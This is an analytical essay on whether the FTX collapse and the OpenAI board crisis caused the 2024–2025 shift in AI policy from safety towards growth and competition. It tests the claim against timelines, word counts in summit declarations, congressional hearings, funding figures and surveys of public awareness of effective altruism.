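# Did effective-altruist scandals cause the AI policy turn? Chronology and counterfactual tests

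## The causal claim, the dates and the tests

In the AI policy turn of 2024 and 2025, several governments, above all that of the United States, replaced safety as the leading aim of AI policy with growth, adoption and competition. In the autumn of 2023 President Biden had signed an executive order on AI safety, and the British government had hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Less than fifteen months later President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. One explanation is that two public disasters linked to effective altruism, a movement that had supplied much of the AI safety cause with money and people, discredited those who were warning about AI, and governments stopped listening to them. The disasters were the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 and the fight over OpenAI's leadership in November 2023.

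### Effective altruism's money and people

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good. It began in 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities (Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). Malaria nets were the model cause, because a net costs little and can save a life. Part of the movement later adopted longtermism, the view that protecting future generations from catastrophe should be a top priority, and now funds and staffs work on catastrophic AI risk. The movement still supports its older causes. The philosopher Peter Singer, who helped launch it, replies to its current critics that its donors have sent $1.4 billion to charities expected to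 save over 340,000 lives (Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*).

In October 2022, a month before FTX fell, MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* described two very large funders of the movement. One was Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, who planned to give away up to $1 billion by the end of that year. His FTX Future Fund had already made 262 grants and investments, including one to an academic working on AI alignment. The other was Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, which had put $260 million into "potential risks from advanced AI".

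Bankman-Fried's money disappeared with his company, but Moskovitz and Tuna continued to fund AI safety through their foundation, since renamed Coefficient Giving. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the foundation reports AI safety commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion likely in 2026. So the field's largest EA funder doubled its commitments in the year when Washington turned away from safety. FTX would presumably have added more, but if the scandals hurt the cause in government, they probably did so by damaging its reputation rather than by leaving it short of money.

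Some of the money paid for people close to lawmaking. Politico reported in October 2023, in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, that Open Philanthropy was using a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, to fund the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Senator Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, had three lieutenants on AI legislation, each with a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Open Philanthropy had also given $97 million in two grants to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and $15.5 million that spring to the think tank RAND. In Britain, Politico reported, researchers with EA affiliations largely dominated the government's work on regulating advanced AI.

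The effective altruism movement also had ties to the AI companies. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz joined a $124 million investment in its rival Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy. According to Scribner's *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (2026), neither she nor her brother Dario, the chief executive, has identified as an effective altruist. A photo caption in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) describes Dario Amodei as a key figure in the movement's early days who now denies any link.

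The label "EA-linked" is useful only when its basis is stated, because it can mean that someone receives EA money, comes from the movement or merely has a public association with it. Horizon told Politico that it does not screen fellows for belief in long-term AI risk, so a fellow on an EA-funded salary may not hold any EA views.

### The dates

The events in dispute begin with FTX's bankruptcy and run to the present month.

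| Date | Event | Place in the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 11 Nov 2022 | FTX files for bankruptcy | Supposed cause |
| 30 Nov 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Rival cause |
| 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety, an Open Philanthropy grantee, publishes a statement on extinction risk | Safety advocacy |
| 13 Oct 2023 | Politico reports on EA-funded staff in Washington | Publicity about EA |
| 30 Oct 2023 | Biden signs the executive order on AI | Safety policy |
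| 1–2 Nov 2023 | Britain hosts the Bletchley Park summit | Safety policy |
| 2 Nov 2023 | A jury convicts Bankman-Fried of fraud | Supposed cause |
| 17–21 Nov 2023 | OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman as chief executive; he returns within days | Supposed cause |
| Dec 2023 | EU negotiators agree on the AI Act | Safety policy |
| May 2024 | Chief scientist Ilya Sutskever leaves OpenAI | Shift in the industry |
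| 29 Sept 2024 | California's governor vetoes the AI safety bill SB 1047 | Policy outcome |
| 5 Nov 2024 | Trump wins the presidential election | Rival cause |
| 20 Jan 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's AI order | Policy turn |
| Feb 2025 | Vice President Vance disavows safety as the summits' theme, in Paris | Policy turn |
| 31 May 2025 | David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, ties EA to Biden's AI policy on a podcast | Attack on EA |
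| 23 July 2025 | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan | Policy turn |
| May 2026 | The US government makes model-testing agreements with AI developers | Return towards oversight |
| Mid-Sept 2026 | The Pentagon posts "Americanism, not effective altruism" | Attack on EA |
| 29 Sept 2026 | AI companies sign voluntary commitments in a White House accord | Return towards oversight |
| 3 Dec 2026 | The White House says six companies will form safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December | Return towards oversight |

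FTX's bankruptcy came twenty-six months before the revocation of Biden's order, and AI safety gained ground in government for the first twelve of those months. The OpenAI crisis fits the dates better, since it came within three weeks of the Bletchley summit and the setbacks came after it. The events of 2026 are hard to explain by reputation alone. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit* links AI safety's new prominence in Washington to the release of two powerful models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5. That year's federal steps also went ahead while officials were attacking EA by name.

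An event that comes first need not be a cause. ChatGPT appeared nineteen days after FTX went bankrupt, so every policy change that followed one also followed the other. Two events can also share a cause. ChatGPT's commercial success may have sharpened the quarrel inside OpenAI and separately made politicians want the industry in their own country, in which case the board crisis preceded the policy turn without causing any of it. When Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, Axios' *Doomers have lost the AI fight* (2024) reported that every competitor had embraced Altman's belief in getting AI out quickly and widely. The board crisis may have produced that mood by discrediting caution, but the prospect of large profits would explain it equally well.

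### Who makes the claim

A full argument that runs from scandal to lost reputation to changed policy is hard to find in print. Writers mostly imply the claim. Scribner, for example, writes that Bankman-Fried's conviction damaged the movement's reputation, but attributes the administration's opposition to EA to the fear of falling behind China and doesn't connect the two points.

The most developed account of a backlash is *2024: AI Panic Flooded The Zone, Leading To A Backlash*, a Techdirt article by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and persistent critic of what she calls AI panic. She argues that donors from the EA movement built up hundreds of organisations that warned of extinction, and that these groups won over the media and many politicians in 2023. In her account, they asked for too much in 2024, including bans that would have caught AI models already in use, and people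 recoiled when their ideas were turned into legislation. Her two cautionary tales are SB 1047 and the EU AI Act, whose lead author later said that the regulatory bar may have been set too high.

That is an argument about overreach, and it would work just as well if FTX had been an honest business. Bankman-Fried appears in it as a funder, his fraud conviction is in an endnote, and the OpenAI crisis does not appear. Her figure of $1.6 billion in EA money includes a single cryptocurrency gift of $665 million to the Future of Life Institute and about $780 million in Open Philanthropy grants under headings that cover other global catastrophes as well as AI, so it does not measure spending on AI lobbying.

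Sacks, a venture capitalist who became the White House's AI adviser, has put the political case most bluntly. In a May 2025 episode of the All-In podcast, *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside*, he described a tight network linking effective altruism (with Bankman-Fried as its most notable member), the Biden administration and Anthropic. He said its goal was "global compute governance", meaning national and then international control over the chips that train AI. In November 2025 he went further and called public distrust of AI manufactured, citing Weiss-Blatt's research on the donors (Fortune, 2025).

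Sacks complained that EA had power, which is nearly the opposite of saying that it had lost its standing. He also offered his own counterfactual on the podcast, saying that Trump's election was the only reason the country had left the Biden trajectory. He said he was raising the subject because many Republicans did not realise where the ideology came from or who paid for it. He had an interest in presenting his material as a revelation. But if he was even roughly right about his colleagues, EA's bad name cannot have been what motivated most of them four months earlier, when Trump revoked the order.

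The best-known accusation about the OpenAI crisis came within days from Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. He wrote that if this was "some EA, decel, AI safety coup" ("decel" is slang for someone who wants to slow technology down), the board had destroyed $80 billion of value. Fortune (2023), which quoted him, added that it was hard to know how much EA had contributed. Armstrong predicted that investors would sue but made no prediction about governments.

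Anton Leicht, in his essay *No more neutral experts*, written after the Paris summit, mostly rejects the idea that a damaged reputation was the problem. He calls it a natural reaction to think that the brand is "now marred", but argues that this misses deeper shifts. Politicians had learned something about AI, or thought they had, and no longer needed experts to introduce them to it. They saw AI safety as Biden-era regulation. Voters told pollsters that they supported safety rules but did not rank them among their priorities. Leicht does trace one weakness to effective altruism, but it was a strategic choice rather than a scandal, the early decision to be an elite movement with little to offer the general public.

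### Necessity, contribution and rhetoric

"The scandals discredited AI safety" can mean three quite different things, and much of the disagreement comes from sliding between them.

The boldest version is the necessity claim, that the policy turn would not have happened without the scandals. None of the writers above defends it. Sacks's remark about the election counts directly against it, unless someone can show that FTX or OpenAI's board helped elect Trump.

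The contribution claim is that, without the scandals, the turn would have come later, been weaker or taken another form. This is more plausible but much harder to make precise, because almost any influence would satisfy it. To be useful, the claim has to specify which piece of policy would have been different, such as a vote, a clause in an order or the survival of an institute.

The rhetoric claim is that the scandals supplied language for a turn that had other causes. Nolan and Forlini come close to this claim when they write that attacks on EA became a way for Trump and other opponents of regulation to discredit the wider anxiety about AI before it led to legislation. But the phrases they quote from officials in September 2026 ("dangerous", "sanctimonious rhetoric") concern ideology, not fraud or boardrooms, so hostility to EA may owe less to the scandals than the claim implies. Sacks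 also used language unrelated to EA. On the same podcast he called his opponents leftists and Trump haters and warned of "woke AI", so he would probably have found ways to attack them even if EA had never existed. The line between this claim and the contribution claim is not sharp, because an insult that changed a wavering senator's vote would have helped cause the turn.

### Four events that do not belong on one list

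Accounts of this story usually list four events in sequence: FTX, the OpenAI crisis, the SB 1047 veto and the 2025 federal reversal. FTX was a fraud linked to AI safety through its founder's donations. The OpenAI crisis was a failure of corporate governance, and the role of EA ideas in it is disputed. The veto was a policy outcome, in which Governor Gavin Newsom rejected a bill that EA-funded groups had supported. The 2025 reversal is the US part of the policy turn that needs explaining.

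The veto and the reversal are part of the policy turn, so counting them among its causes is circular. They make up half the list of causes, which makes the list look longer and more damning than it is.

An early part of the turn can help to cause a later part. Leicht describes one way this could have happened: after the fight over SB 1047, anyone could look up which side an expert had taken, and that was enough to discredit many safety advocates in polarised settings. But this makes the bill a step in the process. It leaves open whether a scandal started the process, and counting the veto as both a cause and an effect does not settle that.

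### Four tests

An event passes the but-for test as a cause if the outcome would not have occurred without it. Suppose a woman's alarm clock fails and she misses her train. She would have caught it had the alarm rung, so the failure passes the test. Applying the test to the policy turn means working out what 2025 would have looked like without the FTX collapse and the OpenAI crisis. Nobody can observe that, so the evidence has to be indirect, such as what happened in countries where the scandals were barely news.

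If the railway had also cancelled the 7:40 that morning, she would have missed her train even with a working alarm, and she would have overslept even if the train had run. This is called overdetermination: several causes are each enough for the outcome, so removing any one of them changes nothing. By the but-for test, neither cause made her late, although something plainly did. The policy turn could also be overdetermined. Possible sufficient causes include Trump's election, competition with China, the commercial boom, and the alliance between technology investors and the Republican party. The New York Review of Books pointed out during the campaign that the party's 2024 platform dealt with cryptocurrency and AI in the same passage. If any of these causes would have been enough, the necessity claim is false. The contribution claim could still be true, since the scandals may have made the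 turn come sooner or look different.

Researchers who trace causes through a single case use two further tests. A hoop test checks for evidence that must exist if a hypothesis is true, though finding it does little to confirm the hypothesis. For example, if Tom ate the cake in the office kitchen on Tuesday, he must have been in the office that day. Proof that he was at home would clear him, but his presence would be weak evidence against him because thirty colleagues were there too. For the scandal explanation to pass a hoop test, at least some of the people who reversed the policy must have known about the scandals, and connected them with AI safety, before they acted.

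A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would strongly confirm a hypothesis if found, but whose absence does little to refute it. For the policy turn, this would be a memo, an email or sworn testimony, from before the decision, in which an official gives FTX or the OpenAI crisis as a reason for dropping a safety measure. Officials seldom write such things down, so finding none would prove little. The date alone rules out Sacks's podcast remarks, because he made them four months after the revocation, when he had a policy to defend.

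## How far policy and official language moved, and when

Governments changed their AI policies and official language at different times, and any explanation of the policy turn has to fit those dates. They dropped "safety" from the name of a summit series well before the US federal government reversed its AI policy, and American states kept passing AI laws in record numbers after that reversal.

### Four summit declarations

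The declarations from the international AI summits are the closest thing to a continuous record of official language. They begin at Bletchley Park in November 2023, two weeks before the OpenAI crisis, and continue through Seoul and Paris to New Delhi in February 2026.

At Bletchley, 28 countries and the European Union were mainly worried about "frontier" AI, their term for general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced of the day. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In Seoul six months later, leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals". The priorities agreed in Paris in February 2025 began with access to AI and included jobs and the environment. In New Delhi a year later, governments wrote about skills, science, energy efficiency and affordable computing. They looked partly to "industry-led voluntary measures" for security.

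A hand count of four words in the body of each declaration, excluding titles, headings and lists of signatories, gives a rough measure of the drift. The count includes plurals and compounds such as "risk-based", but not related words such as "safe" and "innovative". Rates are per 1,000 words, so 12 uses of "safety" in Bletchley's 1,135 words give a rate of 10.6. The texts are the UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the Australian government's copy of *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the Paris statement as posted by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), and the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* from the Embassy of India, Belgrade (2026).

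| Declaration | Words (approx.) | "safety" | "risk" | "innovation" | "opportunity" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, Nov 2023 | 1,135 | 10.6 (12) | 15.9 (18) | 1.8 (2) | 2.6 (3) |
| Seoul leaders, May 2024 | 682 | 11.7 (8) | 5.9 (4) | 4.4 (3) | 2.9 (2) |
| Paris, Feb 2025 | 796 | 5.0 (4) | 1.3 (1) | 3.8 (3) | 1.3 (1) |
| New Delhi, Feb 2026 | 891 | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 3.4 (3) | 1.1 (1) |

*Rates per 1,000 words, with the number of uses in brackets.*

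CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, reported that "risk" and "safety" do not occur in the Delhi declaration at all, and that is correct. Even "safe" is missing. But "innovation" did not take their place. Its rate went up at Seoul and then slipped a little, while "opportunity" became rarer. What did spread was the vocabulary of diffusion without obligation: "adoption" occurs six times in the Delhi text and "voluntary" ten times, and neither word occurs at Bletchley. (Those two are weaker evidence than the four in the table, since anyone who reads the Delhi text before choosing words to count will find some that suit.)

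It is unclear whether the decline in "safety" language had begun by the Seoul summit, six months after the OpenAI crisis. Leaders there used the word at a slightly higher rate than the Bletchley signatories had, but three of their eight uses are in proper names, such as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Without proper names, the rate falls from 9.7 at Bletchley to 7.3 at Seoul, then to 3.8 and 0. The ministers' statement from the next day is evidence against a decline at Seoul. It is longer, uses "risk" 22 times, and covers chemical and biological weapons, models that evade human oversight, and thresholds for "severe" risk in more detail than anything from Bletchley. The decline therefore began somewhere between May 2024 and February 2025, and the counts are too small to date it more precisely.

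The change is plain by the Paris summit. Three of the statement's four uses of "safety" are in one paragraph, which commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their work on the subject. The only risk the signatories promised to keep addressing was to "information integrity".

The name of the summit series changed before the text did. The Bletchley signatories had expected "future international AI Safety Summits". South Korea called its meeting the AI Seoul Summit, and the leaders who met there on 21 May 2024 looked forward to "the upcoming AI Action Summit to be held in France". In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, a participant wrote that Paris was about "adapting to post-election political realities". That may well be true of the speeches, but France had settled on the name more than five months before the American election.

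The summit's name changed within six months of the OpenAI crisis. Nothing else in the summit record fits the timing as well for anyone who blames the crisis, but timing is the only evidence of a link. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, attributes the new framing to President Macron's wish to convey optimism and opportunity, and none of these texts connects that wish to the crisis.

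One limit on the counts is that hosts have great influence over a summit's theme. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that the early hosts had expertise in advanced AI safety, which later hosts might not share to the same degree, and that France widened the agenda to subjects such as the future of work and culture. The host changed with every summit, so with only four summits no statistical method could separate the effect of the date from the effect of the host.

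The signatories changed as well. Ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul leaders' declaration. China signed at Bletchley, did not sign the Seoul declaration, and signed again at Paris, as *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) recounts. The Paris statement has 60 signatories, and the Indian embassy lists 89 for the Delhi declaration. Most of the new signatories have no frontier AI company to regulate and have good reason to want cheaper access to AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign at Paris, so the drop in uses of the word "safety" there does not reflect either government's language. Both endorsed the Delhi declaration.

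Officials also settle most of the wording in advance. The Council of the European Union (2025) sent delegations the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* three days before the Paris summit opened. The Council's draft of the *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), dated eight days before the Delhi meeting, already contained neither "safety" nor "risk". The turning points therefore came an unknown number of weeks before the summits.

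### Two executive orders

President Biden's October 2023 order has "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" in its title (*Executive Order 14110*, Federal Register, 2023). It opens by describing AI's "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril" (Biden administration, 2023). The perils it lists there are mostly ordinary ones: fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs and weaker competition, along with risks to national security. Catastrophic risk, the issue effective altruists had pressed hardest, was only one of the order's concerns.

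President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. The revocation was item (ggg) in a long list within a general order, according to a note to the US Code (CounselStack, *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*). Three days later he signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. Its stated policy is to preserve and extend the country's "global AI dominance", with national security, a competitive economy and human flourishing as the goals (Federal Register, 2025).

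Trump's order, at about 650 words, uses "innovation" twice (3.1 times per 1,000 words) and never uses "safety", "risk" or "opportunity". "Safe" appears once, in the title of the order he had just revoked. Comparing these rates with those for Biden's order would be misleading because the two are different kinds of document. Biden's fills 36 pages of the Federal Register and instructs much of the federal government, while Trump's fills two pages and clears away an old policy, so it has little occasion to mention risk. The stated aims are a better guide than the word rates, and they clearly shift from managing dangers to winning a competition.

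The purpose clause of Trump's order also calls for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". This is an objection to progressive politics in AI systems and has little to do with warnings about extinction. The clause does not mention FTX, OpenAI or effective altruism, though direct evidence that the scandals influenced the policy would be unlikely to appear there.

The language of leadership also predates Trump. On 14 January 2025, six days before leaving office, Biden signed an order titled *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*. It opened federal land to fast-tracked data centres and their power supplies, to keep the country ahead in frontier AI. Biden's safety order was still in force, and the two policies coexisted for less than a week.

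### Congressional hearings

The change in Congress is usually illustrated with two Senate hearings held about two years apart. *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025), from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, contrasts them. On 16 May 2023 the Judiciary Committee held "Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence", where senators and witnesses discussed a new federal regulator, licences for AI developers and an international body. On 8 May 2025 the Commerce Committee held "Winning the AI Race", where the chairman, Ted Cruz, wanted to remove restraints on the AI supply chain and beat China. Sam Altman of OpenAI testified at both, urging Congress to regulate AI in 2023 and telling senators in 2025 that making companies get approval in advance would be "disastrous".

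The contrast is real, but the choice of hearings makes it look greater. The two committees have different jobs, and Democrats controlled the Senate in 2023 while Republicans controlled it in 2025. R Street also took a side in the debate. Its representative testified at three House hearings that spring and supported, among other things, a pause on state AI laws. R Street says those hearings dealt with competition from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, European and state regulation, and the government's own use of AI. DeepSeek had released its R1 model in late January 2025, within days of Trump's inauguration, so the fear of China had a separate, recent cause.

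It also had a longer history than R Street's contrast suggests. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, coded six hearings on AI oversight that a Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. Three ideas kept coming up: that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop it, and that American companies were building it in line with American values. At the first hearing, in May 2023, six months before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Democratic Senator Chris Coons worried about Chinese AI reinforcing the values of the Communist Party, and his fellow Democrat Cory Booker said there was "no way to put this genie in the bottle".

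Leach is a critic of the industry's influence, and she illustrates her themes instead of reporting how often each one occurred. Her hearings stop in 2024, so she cannot show whether the themes became more common. She does establish that the language of 2025 was already in use when Congress was most interested in regulation. Her witness list also shows that the OpenAI crisis, whatever it did to Helen Toner's reputation, did not keep her from testifying in the Senate. Toner, who appeared at the last of the six hearings, was one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, and her employer at Georgetown had received large grants from Open Philanthropy.

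The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the latest edition of an annual survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, covers a longer period. It counts 18 witnesses at AI hearings across both chambers in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. The sevenfold jump came in the year after FTX collapsed, which was also ChatGPT's first full year. It would be misleading to say that attention fell after either scandal.

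Between the Congress of 2023–24 and the first year of its successor, industry's share of witnesses rose from 27% to 37%, while academia's fell from 25% to 15% and government's from 15% to 10%. The remaining category, which includes civil society groups and nonprofits, grew from 33% to 38%. If EA-funded nonprofits had lost invitations to testify because of the scandals, the loss should appear in this category, although it is so broad that other groups could have filled the gap. Stanford HAI also counts witnesses by subject, with 113 on general AI governance and 74 on national security and defence, but these totals combine the years 2017 to 2025, so they can't be used to date any shift.

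AI executives' writing suggests an earlier shift. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) coded 14 of their texts, published between 2017 and 2025, sentence by sentence for excessive faith in technology as the answer to social problems. Such language generally increased after ChatGPT appeared, and the writers also came to differ more from one another. The sample is small and covers executives rather than governments. The timing alone cannot show whether ChatGPT or the FTX scandal caused the change, but a striking new product is a much more plausible reason for technologists to become more confident than a cryptocurrency fraud.

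### Rules, budgets and institutions

Language is cheap to change. Laws, budgets and agencies are slower, and in these years some of them moved in the opposite direction.

American states enacted fewer than ten AI-related laws in 2020 and 150 in 2025, by Stanford HAI's count. Federal AI regulations rose from one in 2016 to 58 in 2025, with the steepest increase after 2022 and no drop when Trump took office. These counts don't distinguish measures that expand AI regulation from measures that limit or reverse it. The federal total for 2025 includes Trump's order removing Biden's policies, and the state total includes a Montana law that protects a "right to compute" against government restriction. The state total also leaves out any law that does not contain the phrase "artificial intelligence".

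Still, some AI rules became stricter in 2025. The EU's obligations for general-purpose AI models began to apply in August, including risk assessments for the models judged most dangerous. In September, California enacted SB 53, which requires safety disclosures from large developers. The US Senate had by then removed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The EU's obligations became law before the reversal in Washington, so they may reflect how hard it is to stop a statute more than what European leaders wanted by 2025.

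Budgets do not yet show a turn. Cumulative totals in Stanford HAI's report imply that American public spending on AI grants and contracts was about $4.0 billion in 2022, $4.9 billion in 2023 and $5.9 billion in 2024. The figures end just before the federal reversal, and they do not separate safety research from the rest, so safety funding could have fallen or risen while the total grew.

Governments were still committing to new AI safety institutes six months after the OpenAI crisis of November 2023. Britain and the United States had set up the first of these public bodies, which study and test advanced models, in the month of the crisis. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* (2025) lists pledges of further institutes from eight more countries and the EU at the Seoul summit in May 2024. *From Turing to Tomorrow* describes the voluntary commitments that developers including Google, Anthropic,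 Meta and OpenAI itself made at the same summit to write safety frameworks for their most advanced models.

The first clear step back from oversight came in 2025, when the Trump administration turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. R Street expected the centre to focus more on promoting AI than restricting it. The office still existed when federal policy moved back towards oversight in 2026.

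Legislatures outside the United States were also paying more attention to AI. Stanford HAI found 1,889 mentions of AI in legislative proceedings across 75 countries in 2024, up from 1,557 in 2023. A mention may warn about AI or promote it, so the 21% increase shows little beyond greater attention.

### When each indicator turned

The distances below run from FTX's bankruptcy on 11 November 2022 and from Altman's dismissal on 17 November 2023, rounded to the nearest month.

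| Indicator | Change of direction | Months after FTX | Months after OpenAI crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit series loses "safety" from its name | By May 2024 | 18 | 6 |
| "Innovation" becomes more common in summit declarations | May 2024 | 18 | 6 |
| "Safety" and "risk" become rarer in summit declarations | Between May 2024 and Feb 2025 | 18–27 | 6–15 |
| "Opportunity" becomes rarer in summit declarations | Feb 2025 | 27 | 15 |
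| Industry's share of congressional witnesses jumps | Jan 2025, with the new Congress | 26 | 14 |
| US executive policy | 20 Jan 2025 | 26 | 14 |
| Senate hearings turn from rules to competition | By May 2025 | 30 | 18 |
| US safety institute loses "safety" from its name | By June 2025 | 31 | 19 |
| "Safety" and "risk" disappear from summit declarations | Feb 2026 | 39 | 27 |
| Mentions of AI in 75 legislatures | No fall by end of 2024 | – | – |
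| US public spending on AI | No fall by end of 2024 | – | – |
| Federal AI regulations and state AI laws | No fall by end of 2025 | – | – |

Some of these dates are less precise than others. We know the exact day Biden's order was revoked. The date of the change in witnesses partly reflects how Stanford HAI reports the data. It gives witness shares for each two-year Congress, which would hide a gradual change during 2024. The tone of the hearings could have changed at any point in the two years between R Street's examples.

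The FTX collapse matches the timing of the policy turn poorly, because no indicator turned against safety in the year after the bankruptcy. Biden's executive order and the Bletchley summit might have been stronger without the collapse, but counting words or witnesses can't test that.

The timing of the OpenAI crisis fits the changes at the summits better than those in the United States. The American changes cluster between January and June 2025, more than a year after the crisis and just after a new president and a new Congress took office. A damaged reputation could have such a delayed effect if the people who held the damage against AI safety had to win an election before they could act. In that case the election explains much of the American change, and the scandal explanation still has to pass its hoop test.

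## The FTX collapse of November 2022

FTX was an exchange where customers bought, sold and stored cryptocurrencies. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also founded the trading firm Alameda Research. He told FTX's customers that their deposits were safe and kept separate from the company's own money. But he had associates alter FTX's code so that Alameda could withdraw almost without limit, and he spent the deposits on investments, property and political donations, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced To 25 Years In Prison* (2024). Prosecutors put the theft from customers at more than $8 billion.

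AI played no part in the fraud, but the collapse could have affected AI policy by cutting off money for AI safety, damaging effective altruism's reputation, or changing the politics of cryptocurrency.

### What the Future Fund gave to AI safety

Bankman-Fried's main vehicle for longtermist giving, the FTX Future Fund, launched in late February 2022. By June the Future Fund had committed about $132 million across its 262 grants and investments. AI accounted for 76 of them, more than any other field, but for only $20 million, or 15% of the money. Biosecurity received $30 million and effective altruism itself $34 million. (The AI figure leaves out some indirect support, such as part of a $15 million grant to Longview Philanthropy, which passes money on to several longtermist causes.)

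Most of the AI grants were small. Sixty of the 76 came through "regrantors", outsiders the fund had given budgets to spend on projects they knew about. The examples the fund published were mostly technical research and training, including $1.5 million for work on alignment theory at Cornell's mathematics department and up to $490,000 for a summer course in machine-learning safety. One of the few obviously connected to government was a $1 million grant to the Federation of American Scientists to employ two people for three years on high-skill immigration and AI policy.

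The fund had been open for about four months, so $20 million works out to roughly $60 million a year, about a third of what Open Philanthropy committed to AI safety in 2024. The loss may have been much bigger if Bankman-Fried had kept to his billion-dollar plans, but nobody can say how much of that money would have gone to AI.

The fund closed when FTX failed. The bankruptcy estate recovered some of the money FTX had already given. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to repay about $27 million, all that it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

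Other donors mostly kept giving. West (2023), in *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, gathered accounts from fundraisers and guessed that donations to specific causes had hardly fallen, apart from the loss of FTX's money. A couple of significant donors had become more cautious about funding efforts to build the EA movement. West's evidence was anecdotal and came from people inside the movement, but Open Philanthropy's later spending on AI is consistent with it.

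### What the political money bought

Bankman-Fried and other FTX executives gave more than $71 million in political contributions in the two years before the 2022 midterm elections, according to campaign records cited in Roll Call's *Bankman-Fried used customer funds for campaign largesse, charges say* (2023). Prosecutors alleged that he wanted to raise FTX's profile and win over candidates who could help pass favourable laws. They also alleged that two associates were straw donors who gave his money under their own names. Fortune (2023) reported that the indictment described more than 300 such contributions and an internal spreadsheet recording over $100 million in political giving.

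No jury ruled on the campaign-finance charges against Bankman-Fried. Prosecutors dropped a planned second trial in December 2023 (Fortune, *Campaign finance charges against girlfriend of FTX exec show political fallout*, 2024).

The spending closest to effective altruism went through Protect Our Future, a political action committee founded in January 2022 to elect "champions for pandemic prevention". According to FactCheck.org's profile, *Protect Our Future PAC* (2022), the committee had raised $28 million by the end of June, $23 million of it from Bankman-Fried. By late July it had spent $21.3 million, all in Democratic House primaries. About half of that supported one candidate, Carrick Flynn in Oregon, who lost. Candidates it supported in Georgia, California and North Carolina won their primaries, though this doesn't show that the money made the difference.

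Some of this spending may also have served FTX. *Protect Our Future's Crypto Politics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects press reports on the overlap. One concerns Maxwell Frost, a Florida candidate whom the committee supported with nearly $1 million, almost all of it after he announced a crypto advisory council. The Washington Times (2022) reported that Bankman-Fried's spending on Washington lobbyists rose from $50,000 in 2021 to $640,000 in 2022, and linked the increase to his plans for the digital-coin market.

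None of these campaigns was about AI. In 2022 FTX's founder was spending his political money to draw attention to pandemics and probably to win goodwill for crypto, so the collapse took away very little political support that AI safety already had. If FTX had survived, he might have become a major donor to politicians who favoured AI safety, and the loss of that potential donor could have mattered in 2024.

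### How the public saw effective altruism

The collapse could have turned voters against AI safety only if they knew what effective altruism was, and hardly any did. *How many people have heard of effective altruism?* provides a baseline from a survey of American adults taken seven months before the bankruptcy. Three later surveys are reported in *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* (2023), in *Pulse 2024*, and in a second wave of the Pulse survey that Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in the movement, ran in early 2025.

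| Date | US adults surveyed | Claimed to have heard of EA | Showed real awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 6,130 | 19% | 2.6% |
| October 2023 | – | 16% | about 1–3% |
| July–Sept 2024 | 4,890 | 12% | under 1% to 2% |
| Feb–April 2025 | about 5,600 | 12% | about 1–2% |

*The last column depends on how strictly the researchers judged people's answers, and the checks varied between surveys, so small differences mean little.*

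The last two columns differ because of how the polls were conducted. "Effective altruism" sounds like something people should have heard of, so some claim to know it when they don't. In a 2025 survey, about 8% of respondents claimed to know of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up. A 2023 YouGov poll that put familiarity with EA at 22% did not check for such false claims.

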